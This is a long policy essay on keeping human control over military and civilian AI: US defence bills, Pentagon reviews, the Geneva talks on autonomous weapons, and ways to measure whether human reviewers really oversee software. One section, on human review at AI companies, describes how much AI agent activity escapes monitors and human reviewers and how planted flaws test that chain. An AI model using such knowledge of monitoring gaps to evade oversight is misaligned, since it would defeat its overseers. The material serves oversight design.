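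Other senators wanted a wider rule. Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets, and would make individuals accountable for each system. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines that responsibility as an ability a person has in relation to a weapon, which is closer to something a tester could examine. The committee took up substantial parts of Kelly's bill.

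The committee sent the defence bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the war with Iran. According to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more latitude, telling it to update its own policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that this version also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents.

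On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put such rules in the final bill. No final text was public in early December, so the human-judgement provisions were not law. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubts in Congress about another part of the package, a new command for autonomous warfare.

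### Who would do the testing

The committee's text would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With less money and more weapons to assess, the office would have to test fewer systems, run shorter trials or rely on the services' own results. The 100 trials in the radar-munition example might be cut to 30, and 30 trials without an error would show only that the error rate was below about 10%.

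The Senate's proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems would have its own authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers who work beside crews understand how those crews use a weapon. But a command that exists to field autonomous weapons has an interest in passing them, and a weakened independent office would struggle to check its results.

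### Ten days for a legal review

In autumn 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum on counter-drone systems that generally limits legal reviews to 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information, according to a Pentagon release carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The services must share completed reviews and must not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If an approving official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

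The memorandum treats delay as an operational risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". An official who refuses a request must also send written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's hub for counter-drone work. A corrected copy dated 5 November sends completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser to the Pentagon's general counsel. An earlier version had named a deputy general counsel.

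The rules respond to a real problem. Drones have killed American soldiers and flown over bases in the United States, and two services waste time when they review the same jammer separately. Ten days may be plenty for a lawyer to review a familiar device with a complete test file. The limit starts only when the information arrives, so in principle a reviewer can insist on better tests first.

In practice, when a reviewer asks for more tests, someone has to record the resulting delay as a risk. The release mentions no matching duty to record the risk of approving too soon. The limit also affects systems that other checks may miss. Directive 3000.09 allows a drone defence supervised by a person to skip the senior review, so the legal review is one of the few times anyone outside the project examines it. A simple correction would be to have the reviewer state, with each approval, which tests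 were missing and what limits on use make up for them.

The memorandum affects how carefully these systems are checked for legality. It does not change the policies on using them or authorise anyone to break the law.

### Britain, France and China

A 2022 British policy paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence explained that this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI, turned the paper's ethical principles into duties within the ministry, with senior officers responsible for applying them. It covers AI throughout defence, so it is broader than the American directive and easier to apply to software that recommends targets.

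The British phrase is no more exact than the American one. Requiring project teams to set figures for the NATO group's six dimensions of human control would make it more exact. The British government has also declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, although a House of Lords committee recommended adopting one in 2023. Without a definition, nobody can disprove a minister who says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons.

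In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could act without any human control, and accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions that include a human chain of command and control of the risks. The government has taken the same position. Few armed forces want a weapon entirely outside their control, so rejecting the first category excludes little, and the protection depends on how the ministry applies its conditions to the second.

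China has joined Additional Protocol I, which requires it to review its weapons, but it has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its clearest statement is a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks, which describes unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features: lethality, no human control during the whole task, no way to stop once started, indiscriminate effects, and the ability to develop beyond human expectations by learning. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, adding a stop button is enough to make it acceptable. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate's clause would make the US side of that understanding law.

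Published rules make a state easier to criticise. The United States looks bad in much of this section because its directive, audits and bills are public, whereas outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese reviewer has ever rejected a weapon.

### Directive or statute

An audit in October 2026 showed that internal guidance can fall short in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 department memo. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least first steps. But four of the ten officials reported requirements that did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon office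 that helps teams apply the principles had three of its ten authorised staff. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that a memo ranks below a department instruction.

The table compares that kind of memorandum with a directive and an act of Congress.

| | Memorandum of principles | Directive | Act of Congress |
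|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The department's leaders | The department's leaders, or the president by ordering them to | Congress |
| Who can grant exceptions | Project teams, in effect | The deputy secretary, for the senior review | Only the officials the act names |
| Who can see compliance | Auditors, when they ask | Reviewers, and committees that receive reports | The same, and the public if the act requires it |
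| Who can sue over a breach | Almost nobody | Almost nobody | Few people, unless the act gives them a right |

A directive's main strength is that officers must obey it. It can also be far more detailed than a bill, and the department can correct it when a weapon fails in an unforeseen way. These are good reasons to keep the testing methods in a directive, but they do not apply to the basic duty, which should not depend on who is secretary. Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive with one memorandum, and the Pentagon can make the changes without a vote. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, Kelly's provision would effectively override that order if Congress passed it.

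The public can see very little about compliance. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Members of Congress see somewhat more. Earlier defence acts require reports to them, and the act for fiscal year 2026 has a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

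A statute would give victims of a mistaken strike limited help, because American law bars most claims that arise from combat and courts generally decline to judge the choice of military targets. Service members usually can't sue the government over injuries suffered on duty. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon only because the department had acted against it under procurement statutes that courts review. Enforcement of a defence statute would therefore depend mostly on Congress, which can refuse to fund any weapon without a completed review. Congress could also require the department to publish each year how many systems senior officials had reviewed, refused and exempted by waiver, without disclosing how any one weapon works.

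## International rules on autonomous weapons and military AI

A government can change its own military rules, and other states can't enforce them. Many governments therefore want a treaty under which states would owe one another a duty to keep meaningful human control over weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

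### How the convention works

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, and states can add new ones. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. If each party had only a 1% chance of objecting to a paragraph and decided independently, the chance of at least one objection would be 72%. Real governments coordinate and often give way, but the calculation helps explain why negotiators drop paragraphs that have wide support.

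Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* says that experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7* describes how the United States, France, Russia and Britain objected in 2019 to any reference to human control and tolerated only "consideration of the human element". The group's main conclusion in 2023 was that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) called this circular, which is fair because the law already forbids such weapons.

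Later in 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task. It had until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let supporters of a treaty and supporters of guidelines work on the same document. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it as delegations commented, so they called it the rolling text. The delegations had 30 days of formal meetings over three years to finish it.

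### From the December draft to the September report

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person has set the target parameters. The draft prohibits using such weapons if they are inherently indiscriminate, if they cause unnecessary suffering, or if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as humanitarian law requires.

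The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists what states should do to ensure it:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal duties
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission
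- ensure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

A weapons reviewer could turn much of this list into numerical limits. For example, a state might limit a radar-hunting munition to one type of radar, two hours, 400 square kilometres of open sea and one strike. An investigator could then compare the flight log with those limits. But the draft leaves the figures to each state and says only that states "should" take the measures.

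The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, officially on 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement. Delegations described the text the following week at a meeting to prepare the November conference, and the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes a transcript. The table compares the December draft with their descriptions and with an account by Human Rights Watch.

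| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Use prohibited | Restrictions kept |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No specific prohibition |
| Making, acquiring or transferring unlawful weapons | States to refrain | Removed |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | Human intervention needed if significant | Removed |
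| Legal reviews after modification | Expected for significant changes | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Removed |
| Users' understanding | States to ensure that abilities and limits "are understood" | Effects must be such that they "can be understood" |

The definition survived best. Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch read out how the group understood it. A weapon falls within the definition if it is capable of acting this way, whatever its designers intended, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules by advertising a different main purpose. He also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that the attack's planners have identified. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction, which may be why the United States could praise the result.

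In den Bosch also explained in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) why he dropped the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, but "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

The rule on self-modification was apparently dropped in the last hours of the talks. On 4 September Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters, but a week later Norway listed human authorisation of material changes to missions and targets among the measures left out of the report.

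The terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also removed from the text at a late stage. Brazil told the September meeting that most of them had been in every earlier version, but they do not appear in the December draft. They were in the July 2026 draft, in a paragraph that the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep. The day before the deadline, in den Bosch clarified some terms that certain delegations did not accept as part of humanitarian law, apparently these four, but they were still removed.

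The report probably keeps some version of the limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and of the rule on timely deactivation. No delegation said either had been lost, and Norway said the report contained basic measures for keeping control. But Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and the ICRC said the report mostly restates general principles.

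According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

### What the cuts mean for design

Much of a commander's control over a munition depends on what engineers decided years earlier, such as whether it has a data link, whether its search area has a hard boundary, and whether the launch screen shows what it will do if a radar switches off. A commander cannot add these features before an attack. The December draft would have asked states to take the rules into account at the design stage. The report leaves this out, so it offers little support for human-centred design as an international obligation.

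Losing the predictability requirement matters because, as Billings argued about cockpits, people cannot monitor automation whose normal behaviour they can't foresee. That requirement would also have been one of the easier ones to test, by comparing trained crews' predictions with a simulation. On traceability, the report is weaker than the Pentagon's directive, which requires technology that the relevant staff can audit.

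Changing "are understood" to "can be understood" creates the same gap as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, since a state could comply even if none of its crews understood the weapon. But in den Bosch's reason for the change was sensible, because it is hard to guarantee that a person understands something.

In September, delegations also switched from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". If the report uses the new order, "human" describes only the judgement, and a state could argue that another machine may exercise the control. Most delegations would reject that reading, and France described the report as confirming that humans exercise control.

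Some of what was dropped could return. France listed testing, accountability, reviews of modified weapons and limits on self-modification as subjects for further work. The United States said the group had simply run out of time on how existing law applies and when to review modifications.

### The November conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiating a treaty, and the ICRC wanted the negotiations held in 2027. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* reported that the United States had suggested taking five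 years to draft non-binding guidelines.

Procedure took up much of the week. Russian objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Delegates spent hours on a few words and finished after four on Saturday morning. They never formally reviewed the convention, the task for which the conference is named. Such problems were not new. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

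Some delegations refused "negotiate", one of the disputed words, so the conference settled on "develop", its president told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The new mandate covers 2027 and 2028. The expert group will develop an instrument on applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, Anews reported.

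The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate watered down. Both views have some merit. The group previously had to list elements of an instrument, and now it has to write one. But the states that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026 can refuse a binding form in 2028, and the consensus rule will again let any one of them block it. The mandate's subject may also be a problem, because if the group's main task is to apply existing law, opponents can argue that a new prohibition is outside that task.

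### The case for new prohibitions

The ICRC wants new prohibitions on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on all others. It describes weapons that target people as those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

The ICRC's argument against using autonomous weapons to target people is mainly about error. The law protects wounded or surrendering soldiers from attack, and an ICRC legal adviser told WGCU that machines can't read the signs of surrender as a person can. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. WGCU's report gives the example of a swarm of drones programmed to kill everyone who carries a poster.

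For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but an hour later it may be full of civilians again, and a weapon already launched would not detect the change.

The ban on targeting people is practical to enforce because an inspector can check whether a weapon's target profile describes a person without deciding how much human judgement is "appropriate". The ban on unpredictable weapons would need a test and a threshold for unpredictability before anyone could apply it.

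The ban on targeting people would also disadvantage an army facing infantry attacks with its radios jammed, because it would have given up a weapon that its enemy might keep. If machines became better than soldiers at recognising surrender, the ban's defenders would have to rely on the argument that being killed by a machine violates human dignity.

### The case for existing law

Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. The United States wants the group to spell out how existing law applies and which measures help states comply. It proposed more meeting days, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

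The best argument for this approach is that nobody yet has good evidence about which measures keep soldiers in control. Definitions written into a treaty in 2027 could be out of date by the time it takes effect, and changing them might again need everyone's agreement. Guidelines are easier to correct. Singapore added that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build and operate these weapons.

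But existing law does not oblige anyone to give commanders the test results they need. National rules do not reliably fill that gap, as the order to rewrite the Pentagon's directive shows. Russia's version of the argument is especially weak, because if every state decides for itself what counts as control, no state can be in breach. The American version could be useful if the measures were specific. Some measures, such as keeping records of target selection and reviewing modified weapons, depend little on the technology and could be made binding now.

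Several governments, including Switzerland and Norway, would accept a mix of binding and non-binding measures. Norway wants prohibitions and regulations alongside practical guidelines. A researcher at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that states have more options than a treaty or nothing.

China's position is harder to classify. It told the September meeting that it supports developing rules within the convention and a mandate that everyone can accept. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's commitment to human control leaves ample room for interpretation.

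### Türkiye's reading

Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and that "must" in the report restates duties a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires weapons reviews, so it would carry out reviews only as far as its own obligations require. It added that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct human control. It also said the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty.

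Türkiye is right about the report's legal status. The group had no power to make law, and France and Portugal, which are friendlier to the text, also stressed that it was not a treaty. Türkiye's statement also has a reasonable principle behind it. International lawyers sometimes treat repeated declarations by states as evidence of customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. If delegations feared that every compromise might later bind them this way, they would agree to fewer.

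Under Türkiye's reading, a government could also ignore every measure the report lists without breaking any new rule, though critics could point out that it had joined in adopting the report.

### Routes outside the expert group

Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference if a majority of the parties agree. According to Human Rights Watch, a majority of the parties (70 of 128) supported negotiations by September. But Article 8 requires states to adopt protocols the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus, so a majority could probably force a conference but not the adoption of a protocol.

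The UN General Assembly decides by vote, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are recommendations and don't bind states. In December 2024 it adopted one by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Perrin, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, 2025). In 2025 a resolution in its disarmament committee asked the expert group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026, 163 states in the same committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, the ICRC said in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That is 84% of the UN's members.

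The UN General Assembly can go further by adopting a treaty itself. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days. States can also leave the UN process, as they did with landmines in the 1990s. South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums, and Russia called other forums counterproductive.

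A treaty on autonomous weapons made without consensus would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel probably wouldn't. It might still influence them. WGCU notes that the United States never ratified the landmine treaty but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. Such rules can be fragile, though. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could still attract some states with large arms industries. WGCU counts France, Germany and Italy among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

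The Geneva definition excludes software such as Maven if a person approves each target, so none of these proposals would cover it. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has a wider scope. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration that affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. The United States and China did not sign. The declaration is voluntary, and fewer countries signed it than the roughly 60 that endorsed a more modest text in Seoul in 2024. It may still help a ministry justify a human-control clause in its contracts.

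US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping reached an understanding on nuclear weapons in November 2024. A year later, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

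The American positions are compatible, because the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, while the resolution also covers the warning sensors, networks and software that inform that decision. But the leaders' statement includes no way for either government to check what the other has automated.

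## Checking control in use and enforcing the duty

A banking regulator can demand records and question staff, which two nuclear rivals cannot do to each other. The bank's officers may have passed their acceptance test, but the software, staff and workload may all have changed since. To find out whether the officers still control lending decisions, an inspector needs evidence from ordinary working days.

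### What to record

The bank's rewritten requirement already calls for a log of what the officer saw, how long they had the file open, what they decided and why. An inspector also needs to know which documents the officer opened and what they checked, because *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the misses in the study of 36 programmers to generic checks that could not have exposed the fault.

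The log should also record pressures on the officer, such as the length of the queue and the daily quota, to help show whether approving was the only practical choice. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, points out that records count an approval as a human decision without showing this. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, overriding the machine must not harm a person's career. An inspector can test this by comparing the appraisals of officers who often override with those of officers who rarely do.

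If the software acts as well as recommends, for instance by sending refusal letters or closing accounts, the log has to list those actions too.

### Four measures and a worked example

The inspector can compute four measures from these records and from errors planted among the live files:

- **Override rate:** the share of recommendations that officers reject.
- **Review time:** the median time on a file, compared with the time a competent officer needs.
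- **Detection:** the share of planted errors that officers catch.
- **Outcomes:** the share of overrides that turn out to be right.

Each measure can mislead on its own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) holds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, but that is true only over enough files. If 0.25% of refusals are wrong, even an officer who catches every error has a 61% chance of having nothing to override in a day of 200 files. That chance falls to 5% only after about 1,200 files. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high override rate does not prove good oversight either, and recommends also reviewing individual cases.

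Suppose two banks each process 20,000 recommended refusals in a year, excluding planted files. At both, officers spend a median of nine seconds on each recommendation and override 0.3% of them. Senior staff check the 60 overrides at each bank and find that 46 were right.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 60 (0.3%) | 60 (0.3%) |
| Median review time | 9 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Overrides that were right | 46 | 46 |
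| Planted errors caught | 92 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Estimated wrong refusals in the year | 50 | 1,150 |
| Estimated wrong refusals missed | 4 | 1,104 |

The estimated number of wrong refusals is the 46 errors that officers caught divided by the share of planted errors they catch. At Bank A, 46 ÷ 0.92 gives 50 wrong refusals, so the officers rarely intervene because the software is rarely wrong. Nine seconds may be enough there if the screen shows the applicant's payslip beside the income figure the software took from it. At Bank B, 46 ÷ 0.04 gives 1,150 wrong refusals, so the officers are rubber-stamping the software's decisions.

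The figure for Bank B is rough because only four planted errors were caught. The true number of wrong refusals could plausibly be anywhere from about 460 to 4,200, and any number in that range would justify stopping the software.

Both estimates also assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. To check this, senior staff can re-examine 200 refusals that officers confirmed at each bank. If the assumption holds, they should find about 11 wrong refusals at Bank B and almost certainly none at Bank A. Finding 11 at Bank A would mean that its planted errors were too easy to spot.

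Bank A's result would satisfy a rule meant to catch errors, but not one that entitles each applicant to have a person consider their circumstances, because nobody can do that in nine seconds.

When officers miss planted errors, the inspector still has to find out why. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), error detection depends on how easy the errors are to detect, the overseer's ability and whether the available interventions work. The ministry's comparison of reviewers with and without the software would also help, and the inspector could repeat it without the daily quota to see whether the pace is causing the misses.

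### When people see only what software flags

Some organisations use AI to decide what people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. One of its estimates implies that people read about 50 out of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

Its main proposal is to plant flaws at the start of the chain and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitors flag 60% of planted flaws and the reviewers catch 90% of those, the chain catches only 54%, though a test of the reviewers alone would show 90%. The paper also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to a person's fix, split into the waits for a flag, a review and a repair. A surge of flags would lengthen the wait for a review even if the monitors worked well.

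A system's accuracy does not show how much human review it needs. *READY or Not* (2026), cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, compares two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The paper treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption.

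### What a commander can check

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that 49 specialists helped to write, defines human agency as the abilities to foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects its use. A commander can turn the acceptance tests for these abilities into routine checks. The commander can compare operators' predictions with the flight log, compare the time they spent reviewing each target with the time available, and hold unannounced drills to measure how long the unit takes to stop the system.

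Planting errors is riskier in war than in a bank, because forces could strike a planted site that reviewers approve. Each planted recommendation therefore needs a lock that keeps it in the reviewers' queue. An air-defence unit should plant false tracks only in a simulator or while another battery covers its sector.

### What courts found when they examined the human part

Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that people had reviewed its decisions to remove drivers for suspected fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of a risk team then took the final step. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond those the software provided. In April 2023 the court found that these reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court Chambers (2023) translates it.

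Uber had not explained how the staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers. Uber had held a personal interview with the fourth before closing the account, and the court accepted that a person had probably intervened. The ruling suggests that the number of reviewers matters less than evidence of what they did. Uber also had to explain its decisions but failed to do so for two of the drivers, and a court found that it owed €584,000 in penalties, according to the drivers' union, ADCU.

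In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending or removing drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for suspected fraud and removals for low ratings. More than 170 drivers had complained through a French human rights group in 2020. PPC Land (2026) reported that the decisions dated from 2018 to 2022. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Six years after the complaint, the two sides still disagree about whether people reviewed the decisions, which a log of reviews would have shown.

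An American case shows that a responsible official's signature can be just as meaningless. U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) examined the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants by the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had given ChatGPT short grant descriptions and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They did not define the term or read the applications. ChatGPT classified a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes as DEI.

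DOGE staff typed the signature of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, on the letters to grantees. McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, and DOGE rejected his request to spare grants with no DEI component. The court found that his role was "limited to permitting his name to be used".

The agency's official record contained 27 documents and did not mention AI. An inspector who relied on it would have seen letters signed by the proper official. After the court ordered further disclosure, the government produced about 3,700 more documents. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), the government argued that ChatGPT's answers had merely provided context, but the court treated them as the government's own. The court ruled against the cancellations because they targeted disfavoured ideas and protected groups, so the case does not establish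 a general right to human judgement.

*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) reviews decisions by European courts and regulators and concludes that a review fails if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it.

Some American states now make the employer prove that the review was real. Colorado's newer law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under rules adopted on 19 November, a score that a recruiter sees before or during a hiring decision counts as having materially influenced it unless the employer shows otherwise. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree. An employer with a good log already has most of that evidence.

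California's approach is weaker. From July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the output first. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) objects that the person may check the output against the software's own data. For example, a warehouse manager could confirm a low productivity score by looking at the data that produced it.

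### Who pays

Fines go to the state, so an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused must claim compensation separately. The EU's data protection law allows such claims for damage that a breach causes. The applicant can claim if the officers accepted the score without real review, but probably not if one read the file carefully and missed the error.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 will help people physically injured by defective AI. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. Claimants must still show a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.

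The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can blame the overseer. If diagnostic software misses a tumour because of a defect and a tired doctor misses it too, the manufacturer remains liable to the patient for the full damage, although it may seek a contribution from the hospital. But the directive does not compensate for purely financial loss or for discrimination alone, so the refused applicant cannot claim under it.

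A hospital or bank that uses a system is generally not liable under the directive unless it substantially modifies the system. Claimants must sue it under national law and usually prove negligence. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a deployer's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

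A claimant therefore has to show that the deployer's oversight was careless and that better oversight would have prevented the harm. Results from planted-error tests would help show both. If a hospital's doctors caught 4% of planted errors and doctors elsewhere caught 92% of the same ones, a court could reasonably infer that competent review would have caught the error that harmed the claimant.

Suppliers and deployers also blame each other. Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none, is suing the company for discrimination. Workday replies that employers make the decisions. Montgomery reports that a federal judge allowed the case to proceed in June 2026 but has not decided who is liable.

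The reviewer nearest the decision may take the blame even when the employer pays the damages. Montgomery calls this position "agency without authority", which is close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Before disciplining a reviewer for a missed error, an employer should have to produce the quota, the queue and the reviewer's results on planted errors. If nearly all reviewers miss errors of that kind, the fault lies with whoever designed the work.

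### Responsibility in war

International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Victims still have trouble using this rule. A strike that kills civilians through a reasonable mistake may not break any law. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts usually treat foreign states as immune from claims over military operations.

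Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, it applies to commanders who knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It does not close the responsibility gap, because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. If nobody intended or foresaw what an autonomous weapon did, there may be no such crime.

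Even when weapons are not autonomous, prosecutions are rare. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, because it concluded they had not known they were attacking a hospital. Armed forces usually investigate their own members and hold most of the evidence. The International Criminal Court can act only where it has jurisdiction and national authorities are unwilling or unable to do so.

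A general who has read test records showing that reviewers catch four in every 100 civilian sites planted in a test would struggle to claim ignorance after a strike on a real one. Commanders therefore have a reason not to test, because they could claim ignorance more easily without the results. A statute or directive has to require testing, and failure to test should itself be an offence under military discipline.

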